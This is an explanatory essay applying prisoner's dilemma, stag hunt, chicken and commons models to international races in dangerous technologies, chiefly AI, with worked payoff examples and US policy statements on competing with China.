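# Prisoner's Dilemmas and Commons Problems in International Agreements on Catastrophic Technology Risks

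## The games used to describe risky technology races

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if everyone makes it. A commons problem is similar but involves many parties, each of whom keeps all the gain from a harmful act and bears only a share of the harm. Scholars of international relations use both ideas to explain why governments struggle to agree on limits to dangerous technologies, even when all of them want to reduce the danger. The early cases involved nuclear weapons. Later writers have applied the same reasoning to engineered pathogens, ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gases and artificial intelligence.

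The danger in these cases is catastrophic, meaning that the harm would be too large for anyone to repair or pay for afterwards. Lawsuits and insurance can compensate the victims of a factory fire, but they would be little use after a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. The danger is also a shared hazard, meaning that it strikes every player, whoever caused it. A country would have good reason to guard against a reactor fault that could poison only its own territory. It has less reason to guard against a laboratory leak that would spread round the world, because foreigners would suffer most of the harm while the country kept the whole benefit of having worked fast.

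A government can order two rival firms to run the same safety tests and fine either one for skipping them, but no authority has that power over two governments. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and several of those members are among the states most likely to lead in a dangerous technology. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argues that states cannot guarantee their own promises because they cannot hand final control of their conduct to anyone above them. Jervis (1978) had already noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors.

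### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states, A and B, are developing the same dangerous technology. Without seeing the other's choice, each must choose whether to restrain, which means developing it at a careful pace, or to race, which means going faster by cutting safety work. A payoff is a number that records how good an outcome is for a state, counting everything it cares about, including security, money, prestige and the fear of an accident. In this example, a state that races alone gets 4, because it gets the technology well ahead of its rival. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both face the danger. A state that restrains alone gets 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

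| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best reply is the choice that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is the best reply either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so B races too, and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. A state that switched to restraint alone would get 0 instead of 2. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could get 4 instead of 3 by racing.

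Both states race in any game that ranks the payoffs in this order, from best to worst: racing alone, both restraining, both racing, and restraining alone. The size of the gaps doesn't matter, so both still race if the payoffs change from 4, 3, 2 and 0 to 400, 3, 2 and −50. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, the payoffs can stand for any goals, so two governments devoted to the welfare of their own citizens can end up in the same race as two greedy ones. Each state needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should race. Even if A is certain that B will restrain, A does better by racing, which gets it 4 instead of 3.

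The dilemma can also arise when only one of the two states has these preferences. If A has the payoffs above but B values joint restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3, B prefers to restrain as long as A does. But racing is A's dominant strategy, so A will race. B can work this out, and must choose between restraining for a payoff of 0 and racing for a payoff of 2. Both states race, and both are worse off than under joint restraint. The encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma because it requires B to know A's preferences and to know that A is rational.

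Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that had recruited mathematicians after the war to study military strategy. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The name did not appear in print until 1957. Rasmusen (2000), who tracked down Tucker's unpublished notes, wondered in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"* whether Flood and Dresher, who had the payoff matrix, or Tucker, who had the story, had really discovered the dilemma.

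A treaty that only records good intentions leaves both states racing because it doesn't change the payoffs. Suppose an agreement adds a penalty of size f for racing, in lost trade or reprisals. The payoff is then 4 − f for racing alone and 2 − f for racing against a racer. If f is above 2, restraint is the best choice whatever the other state does, and the problem disappears. If f is between 1 and 2, a race is still possible, because each state does best to restrain if it expects restraint and to race if it expects a race.

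### The stag hunt

Game theorists call that situation a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's 1754 *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men*. Hunters surround a stag. If all keep their posts, all eat well. If one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, the runner eats a little and the others eat nothing. Rousseau used the story to illustrate how early humans managed to cooperate, through a loose association that bound nobody and lasted as long as the need did. According to Oye, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz borrowed it to illustrate the opposite, the failure of common interests where no authority exists.

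The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the top two swapped. Each state gets 4 if both restrain themselves, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains itself alone. Joint restraint and a joint race are both Nash equilibria. If one state abandons joint restraint, its payoff drops from 4 to 3, and if one state alone stops racing, its payoff drops from 2 to 0. Both states prefer joint restraint to every other outcome, but they may still fail to reach it.

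Restraint is the better choice for A only if A thinks the probability that B will restrain is above two thirds. If p is A's estimate of that probability, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4p, while racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The first is larger when p is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will therefore race, even though joint restraint is the outcome it wants most.

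Jervis lists reasons why a hunter might doubt the others even when all of them want the stag. Another hunter may not understand the situation, may lack the self-control to let a rabbit go by, or may suspect a third hunter. Saying any of this aloud makes things worse, because the listeners conclude that the speaker is about to abandon the hunt. Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 in which an official draws up something close to a payoff table. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the two lines would cancel out and the money would be wasted, but Britain would be no worse off strategically. The official recommended building, without mentioning the fourth possibility, that neither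 side builds.

If the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1, the expected payoffs become 3p + 1 for restraint and p + 2 for racing, so a state needs to put the chance of the other's restraint at only one half. Jervis considers the fear of exploitation the strongest force driving states into arms they would rather not have, and he interprets the American dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in terms of that fear. Opponents of the programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. The two camps could have agreed about everything else, including the likelihood that Moscow would hold back, and still have reached opposite conclusions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, so it has much less reason to race early.

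An agreement in a stag hunt therefore needs no punishments in principle. It needs either to raise p, each state's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint, through inspections, exchanges of data and early steps that the other side can see, or to reduce the losses of a state that restrains itself alone. Such an agreement is vulnerable to rumours, since one that lowers the estimate from 70 per cent to 60 is enough to start a race that neither state wants.

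### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. In a technology race with the same structure, each state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both show restraint, 1 for showing restraint alone and 0 if both race. The bottom two outcomes are swapped compared with the prisoner's dilemma, so a joint race is the worst outcome for both states. Each state's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. In one equilibrium A races and B restrains itself, in another B races and A restrains itself, and each state prefers the one in which it races.

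In this game, the more a state trusts its rival to hold back, the more reason it has to race. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, racing brings A an average of 4p and restraint brings 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. A therefore does better to race whenever it thinks the other side more likely than not to hold back, so a reputation for prudence encourages a rival to race. If neither state has any idea who will give way, there is a third equilibrium in which each in effect races with probability one half. Both then race, causing the disaster, one time in four.

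The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment in advance one of the main themes of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other driver to choose between swerving, for a payoff of 1, and crashing, for a payoff of 0. A government can do something similar by spending the money early or staking its leader's reputation on never slowing down. The tactic fails if both sides use it, because neither can then back down. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with brinkmanship on both sides.

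Agreements in such a game tend to be about who gives way and for what compensation. If the racer gives the yielding state 1 out of its 4, the racer ends up with 3 and the yielding state with 2. The yielding state may accept this, and both do better than the 0 they each get if both race. Joint restraint, at 3 each, is also possible, but either state could then get 4 by racing, so the agreement needs some way to keep both states to it, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

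| A state's payoff if | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| it races alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| both restrain | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| it restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In these three games, cooperation is worthwhile but does not happen automatically, which is why, Oye remarks, scholars have studied them so much. He also relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that the games often fit real situations badly. Two states may both prefer an arms race to arms control, which game theorists call deadlock, and then they have no common interest for diplomats to pursue. Or neither state may want to race, whatever the other does, and then a treaty that forbids racing deserves little credit for the peace that follows. Oye advises checking for these simpler cases before turning to the three games.

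### The commons problem

Suppose ten states can each gain 3 by cutting corners on safety, but each state that does so creates a danger that reduces every state's payoff by 1, including its own. Whatever the others do, a state that cuts corners gains 3 and loses 1, leaving it 2 better off than if it had not, so cutting corners is the dominant strategy. If all ten do it, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending at −7, whereas each would have ended at 0 if none had cut corners.

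Let b be the gain to a state that acts, c the loss its act inflicts on each state, including itself, and n the number of states. The states face a prisoner's dilemma when b is larger than c but smaller than n times c, because each state gains by acting but all of them lose if they all act. This holds, for example, when b is 3, c is 1 and n is 10.

Whether states cut corners depends partly on how many of them share the harm. If each act still does 10 units of harm in total but only two states share it, each bears 5, which is more than the gain of 3, so neither cuts corners. With ten states, each bears only 1, and all of them cut corners. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued more generally that the members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, unless someone coerces them or offers each a separate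 reward for contributing. Ostrom records that others came to call this the "zero contribution thesis". Olson did not apply it to small groups, which he thought may manage some voluntary effort, though usually less than would suit them best. He also noticed that smaller members of these groups tend to exploit larger ones. In the ten-state example, if one large state would bear 4 of the 10 units of harm from its own act, it will hold back out of self-interest, and the others can go on cutting corners while they benefit from its caution.

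A few states can also gain by restraining together without waiting for the rest. With equal shares again, if four of the ten restrain and six cut corners, each of the four gets −6, which is better than the −7 each would get without the pact. Each of the six outsiders gets −3, and a member that left the pact would improve from −6 to −4, so every member has an incentive to leave.

The commons problem is usually explained with cattle, and rarely with states. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, which totals −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin was writing about population, but he opened with nuclear arms, quoting two scientists who believed that the superpowers'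 military power was rising while their security fell, and that technology offered no way out. He took the pasture example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, who had compared adding cattle to a man's own field, where they eat into his herd's food, with adding them to a common. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom responded at length to Hardin's remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Hardin later conceded, according to EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*, that he should have written about the *unmanaged* commons.

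Hardin also described a commons in reverse, in which people put something harmful in, such as sewage or chemical waste in rivers. The risk from a dangerous technology is more like this pollution than like grazing. In the grazing case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an empty pasture is hardly ideal, so a rule that removed every cow would go too far. In the ten-state example, by contrast, each act of cutting corners lowers the world's total by 7, so the best number of such acts is zero. But for a technology with large benefits, the best pace may be slower than the race without being a complete halt.

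Some dangers have a threshold. Suppose that nothing happens while five or fewer states cut corners, but a sixth causes a disaster in which every state loses 10. If exactly five are cutting corners, no other state wants to join them, because it would gain 3 and lose 10, and none of the five has any reason to stop. This is a safe Nash equilibrium. Universal corner-cutting is also an equilibrium, because a single state that reforms gives up its 3 and prevents nothing. Which equilibrium the states reach depends on what they know. The encyclopedia makes the same point about voters. When they cannot tell how close the count is, each may reason that one more vote is either futile or superfluous. States that do not know where the threshold lies, or how many others have already cut corners, are in much the same position.

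### Repeated play

The reasoning so far assumes a single choice, but states deal with each other year after year. The first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma already used repeated play. In 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a version of the game a hundred times for pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports the figures. If both players had defected throughout, as the equilibrium required, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. If both had cooperated throughout, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents, which was more than the equilibrium predicted but less than steady cooperation would have brought them.

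Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people settle on Nash equilibria, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a rule of splitting the difference instead. John Nash disagreed, and they printed his reply. He wrote that the hundred rounds were one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. A player could cooperate until the other defected, then defect in every later round. If both players did this, they would be nearly in equilibrium, and exactly so if the game had no fixed end or if they valued later payoffs less than earlier ones.

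His claim is easy to check with the first table. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Both states restrain, and each has threatened to race for ever if the other races once. A state that keeps restraining collects 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ). A state that races collects 4 now and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

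3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, so δ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), which is 0.5. The numerator is what a state gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from successful cheating and the payoff in the race that follows. At a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 22, but at 0.3 cheating is worth more, about 4.9 compared with 4.3.

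The value of δ depends on a government's patience and on the chance that there will be a later round. Oye suggests that a political leader in a final term cares less about later rounds than one who hopes for re-election. If a government values next year at 0.8 of this year, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the relationship ends before then, δ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is just too low for the threat of punishment to work. Cooperation unravels if both sides know which round is last. Nobody can punish what happens in that round, so both race in it. That leaves nothing at stake in the round before, so both race there too, and so on back to the first round. Oye doubts that this matters much between governments, since they rarely know when the last round will come.

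Even with a high δ, repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing in every round is also an equilibrium. The calculation assumes that each side immediately sees and recognises a breach, but in Oye's Cold War examples, Washington and Moscow had different ideas of what counted as a breach of détente. Oye also notes that a government's own agencies and arms suppliers may resist turning a weapons programme on and off as the threat of retaliation requires.

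With ten players, a state that cuts corners gains 2 once and then gets −7 in every later round, so the same threat would deter it at a discount factor as low as 2/9. But the threat is much harder to believe, because carrying it out means that nine states ruin themselves to punish one, and the culprit may reasonably expect them to reconsider. In chicken, repetition can do harm, because a state may refuse to yield today to frighten its rival into yielding tomorrow.

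Repeated play also supports cooperation only if later rounds roughly resemble earlier ones, which Oye regards as the demanding condition. Annual military budgets meet it fairly well, since one year's increase leaves the next year's choices much the same. A surprise attack that could succeed does not meet it, and Oye names global thermonuclear war as the possible exception to the rule that states can expect to keep dealing with each other. A technology that gave its first owner a permanent advantage would raise the same difficulty, because the loser would have no later round in which to retaliate.

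## The view that each state does best by racing

Some strategists believe that advanced AI will give its first owner lasting power over everyone else, and conclude that a state should make sure to get it first. They do not trust a rival to stop, even if it promises to. A state that held back alone would give up its chance at that power and still face the danger, because a rival's carelessness can harm the whole world. Many people who hold this view accept that a joint race is worse than joint restraint, but doubt that joint restraint is possible.

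### The prize and the rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and that even a few months might be enough. He expects the leader to be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could launch.

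The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing tend to use other terms. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". People dispute whether any lead in AI would bring that much power, but the argument for racing is much weaker if none would.

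Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to expect China to compete. He thinks it can build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, having added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole American grid contains. He also thinks it can steal American methods, because American laboratories guard their secrets badly. But if Chinese spies can copy those methods, each American advance also speeds up China, and racing harder widens the American lead by less than it appears to.

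Aschenbrenner considers a treaty on AI fanciful because "breakout" would be too easy. American and Soviet negotiators could cut nuclear weapons in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. Had they cut to near zero, a small secret programme could have put one side far ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would resemble the near-zero case. The mathematics of repeated play supports this worry. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat of an endless race deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the payoff from racing alone were 20 instead of 4, deterrence would require a discount factor of at least 17/18, or about 0.94.

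Realists, the scholars of international relations who stress that states must look after their own security, give a reason for racing that applies even to a state that trusts its rival. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that an insecure state, when offered a bargain, asks which side will gain more, because the other side may later use its larger gain as a weapon. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this concern with relative gains as a formula, in which a state's satisfaction is its own payoff minus a weight w times the amount by which its rival's payoff exceeds its own. When the state is ahead, the second term becomes a bonus.

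Even a modest weight on relative position can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt above, a state gets 4 from joint restraint, and 3 from racing alone while its rival gets 0. If w is one half, racing alone is worth 3 + 1.5, or 4.5, so the state does better by racing even if its rival is certain to restrain. Any weight above one third has this effect, and reassurance about the rival's intentions would not help. The formula also shows how a realist can come to discount a shared hazard. A disaster that harms both sides equally leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the more a state cares about its relative position, the less such a disaster counts in its decision. That reasoning fails if the disaster would destroy both states.

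### The race as American policy

The White House made winning the race official policy in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the task to winning the space race. It recommends removing regulations that slow developers down, building data centres and power plants, enforcing export controls on chips more strictly, and getting allies to build on American technology. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House's announcement (2025) of the plan. The plan also addresses the technology's dangers through research into how AI systems work, tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, and investment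 in biosecurity.

The prize in the plan is partly commercial, so winning it would be less final than winning Aschenbrenner's. A country that loses customers or influence over standards one year can try to win them back the next. The two sides would therefore keep playing, and each could still punish the other for breaking an agreement.

In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. American leaders replied by pointing to China. According to *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* (El Destape, 2026), Senator Ted Cruz said on 10 September that most technology leaders put the American lead over China at about six months. He argued that if the government shut the industry down, China would catch up within six months, move far ahead and leave the United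 States without the tools to defend itself. He also said that China was racing without safety limits.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told a technology forum in March that Congress had a duty to "move at the speed that victory demands" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*, 2026). When an interviewer asked him about regulation in September, he answered that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He added that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI.

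President Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on 14 September (reprinted in a Republic World article of the same name, 2026). In another post, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (The New Republic, *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, 2026). At the United Nations later that month, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Conversation, *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance was more guarded. He said that AI carried obvious risks and that the government wanted to regulate "smartly" while staying ahead of China, though he was suspicious of AI companies' motives for requesting rules (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026).

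David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, rejected a deal for a different reason. He said that China had already refused to slow down and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, agreed that Beijing had rejected calls to slow down, which it regards as an American attempt to stay dominant. But she also said that many Chinese firms accept the need for regulation, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026). Her account is hard to reconcile with Cruz's picture of a rival that takes no precautions.

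All of these officials want to win, but they oppose an agreement for different reasons. Trump sees little danger for an agreement to address, so a reliable way for inspectors to monitor Chinese data centres would give him no reason to change his mind. It would, however, weaken Sacks's objection considerably. Vance accepts that there is a danger, so he might be open to an agreement that left the American lead intact.

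### A lead that buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously and sees it as a reason to race. He expects that controlling superhuman systems will raise new technical problems, and that developers may need to pause for six months at a critical point or spend a large share of their computing power on safety research. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still finish first. With a two-month lead, it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would rush ahead for fear of its rival. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a large lead and "cash in" part of it when the danger is greatest. He proposes that once the United States has clearly won, it should offer its adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for rules against proliferation. He compares this to the American offer of civilian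 nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb.

Amodei makes a similar argument even though he wants development to slow down. He called for democracies to keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room", as quoted by CBS News. If Cruz's estimate of six months is right, the United States is much closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one.

The argument works only if the leader eventually uses its lead to slow down and improve safety. Johnson opposes a moratorium because it would use up the American advantage, and a government that reasons this way at every stage will never find a good time to slow down. The lead would then bring power but no extra safety. The plan also depends on how the rival reacts. If China sped up in response to every American gain, the United States might go through a long race and still end up with a short lead.

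### Who wins when teams can cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of n teams racing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Once a team has won, the losers' precautions don't affect the probability of disaster, because only the winner builds an AI.

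A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is 1, the least skilled team can match the most skilled one by taking no precautions while the other takes all of them. If μ is much larger, cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

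Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the gain from cutting safety is dse/μ. The cost is that the team was already going to win 1/n of the time, and each of those wins now carries an extra risk d of disaster, which makes d/n. The two are equal when

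s = μ/(en),

or when s is 1, if the formula gives more than that. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. The calculation shows why extra teams add danger. A team that is unlikely to win bears little of the risk it creates, because its carelessness usually has no effect. More enmity adds danger because it makes beating a rival worth more.

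If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability k chooses s = k/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability, so a capability of 0.9 leads to a safety level of 0.45 and a capability of 0.2 to one of 0.1. The most capable team always wins. But a weak team has little to lose by cutting almost all its precautions, so the team just above it must cut some of its own to stay ahead, and so on up to the strongest. In the two-team example, the winner's capability averages two thirds and its safety level therefore averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

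If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by e, again up to 1. If the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.5, and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.5. The runner-up could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gains nothing by trying. The leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up would have less to lose from letting it win.

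This version of the model is the closest to Aschenbrenner's argument, and it supports him on one point, that a larger lead allows more safety. When e is 1, a leader with a gap of 0.9 takes a safety level of 0.9, and a leader with a gap of 0.1 takes a level of 0.1. But the model's leader always uses its whole lead for safety, while Johnson would have the United States do the opposite. The model's leader does this because it fears a disaster and gains nothing from winning by more than it needs to.

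The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every column when teams know no one's capability, including their own. At full enmity, private information (each team knows only its own capability) and public information (every team knows all capabilities) are equally dangerous here, but at lower enmity public information is safer. Adding teams raises the risk in every row. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a great deal. If μ is 6, e is one half and information is private, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2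 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the five are unlikely to all be weak.

The finding about information need not conflict with the stag hunt, where inspections and exchanges of data make restraint easier, because the stag hunt concerns information about what a rival is doing and this finding concerns information about how capable the rival is. A government that learns its rival is keeping its promises has less reason to race, while one that learns its rival is only weeks behind may have more. It would be hard for inspectors to show that a rival is keeping its promises without also revealing something about its capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues see a related difficulty, since secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

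The model explains why each team cuts safety, but the paper doesn't recommend racing as a policy. It favours merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust, which lower the danger by reducing the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e). An American leader who treats a Chinese victory as equal to a catastrophe has in effect set e to 1, the most dangerous value the paper considers. Above 1, a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, a case the paper leaves out.

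### When racing is the dominant strategy

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models the choice two governments face in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each government chooses once, at the same time as the other, between restraining, which means keeping to a baseline pace, and racing, which means accelerating and giving less priority to reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI first.

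The letters have the following meanings.

- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the country that comes second and adopts the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country that restrains will still be first when the other races. It lies between 0 and one half. If both countries make the same choice, each has a chance of one half.
- c is the cost of the catastrophic risk that comes with racing. Both countries pay it if either of them races.

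If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the prize (the difference between coming first and second) is 8.

| A country's payoff if | Formula | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| it races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| both restrain | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| it restrains alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, the payoffs are in the order of a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is dominant. When c is 3, they are in the order of a stag hunt. The turning point comes from comparing racing with restraint when the other country restrains. Racing raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Racing is therefore dominant when

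(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In this example, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. It rises with a larger prize or a lower x. A lower x means that racing improves a country's chances more. If x were 0.45, racing would hardly help, the left-hand side would be 0.4, and a danger of only 1 would be enough to produce a stag hunt.

Trump's position corresponds to a c close to 0. A joint race would then harm neither country, so there would be no dilemma for an agreement to solve. Vance's position is closer to c = 1, where the danger is real but smaller than the expected gain from racing.

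The case for racing depends largely on the assumption that once one country races, both lose c whatever the other does, so holding back saves nothing. In the table, a country facing a racer gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining when c is 1, and 3 by racing and 1 by restraining when c is 3. The difference is 2 in both cases and would be 2 for any c, so a government that is sure its rival will race should race too, however large c is. A larger c only lowers how confident a government must be in its rival's restraint before it does better to restrain. It needs to put the chance of that restraint above 2/c, which is 67 per cent when c is 3 and 10 per cent when c is 20.

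The assumption is easy to question, because both countries pay the full c even when the careful country gets to AGI first, which happens a quarter of the time with x at 0.25. If instead the cost falls only when a country that raced comes first, much as only the winner's safety level matters in *Racing to the Precipice*, restraining alone is worth 4 − 0.75c, and a joint race is still worth 6 − c. Restraint is then the better reply to a racer whenever c is above 8, which in this example means the danger is larger than the whole prize. For smaller dangers, racing is still the better reply.

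Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might also add to the danger. If c is 1 when one country races but 4 when both do, a joint race brings each country 2, while restraining alone still brings 3. The game is then chicken, and each country wants the other to restrain itself. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic within their model, but that judgement depends on c being the same whether one country races or both do.

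They list other limitations. Coming second may be better than coming first if a laggard can copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes. Racing may not improve a country's chances if it causes small accidents and a public backlash that slows development, and speed may not add to the risk at all. The size of the prize may be linked to the size of the danger. The model also combines developing AGI and spreading it through the economy into one payoff, although the United States may care more about the first and China about the second. Finally, AGI may never arrive, or may become more likely with each year of research, and a game with a single choice cannot represent these possibilities. They also analysed a repeated version of the game to address some of these limitations.

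The model also simplifies what the two governments know and when they act. They may have private information or judge the same evidence differently. Suppose one puts c at 1 and the other puts it at 3. Racing is dominant for the first, and the second, knowing this, does best to race too, so the less worried government decides the outcome for both. The governments may also act in turn. If c is 3 and one government visibly restrains, the other gets 6 by restraining too and only 5 by racing, so both restrain. If c is 1, the other would race anyway.

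The model also leaves out firms and additional states, any of which could cause the shared harm by racing. If each of five rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent.

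## The view that racing defeats its own purpose

Critics of racing think the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma leave out most of the harm a race would do to the countries in it. Governments race because they fear conquest, foreign domination or a rival's carelessness, but the critics argue that racing makes those losses more likely, even for the winner. If they are right, a state does better to hold back when its rival holds back, and the game is a stag hunt. Some also think that if the danger is great enough, a state should hold back whatever its rival does, so there is no dilemma.

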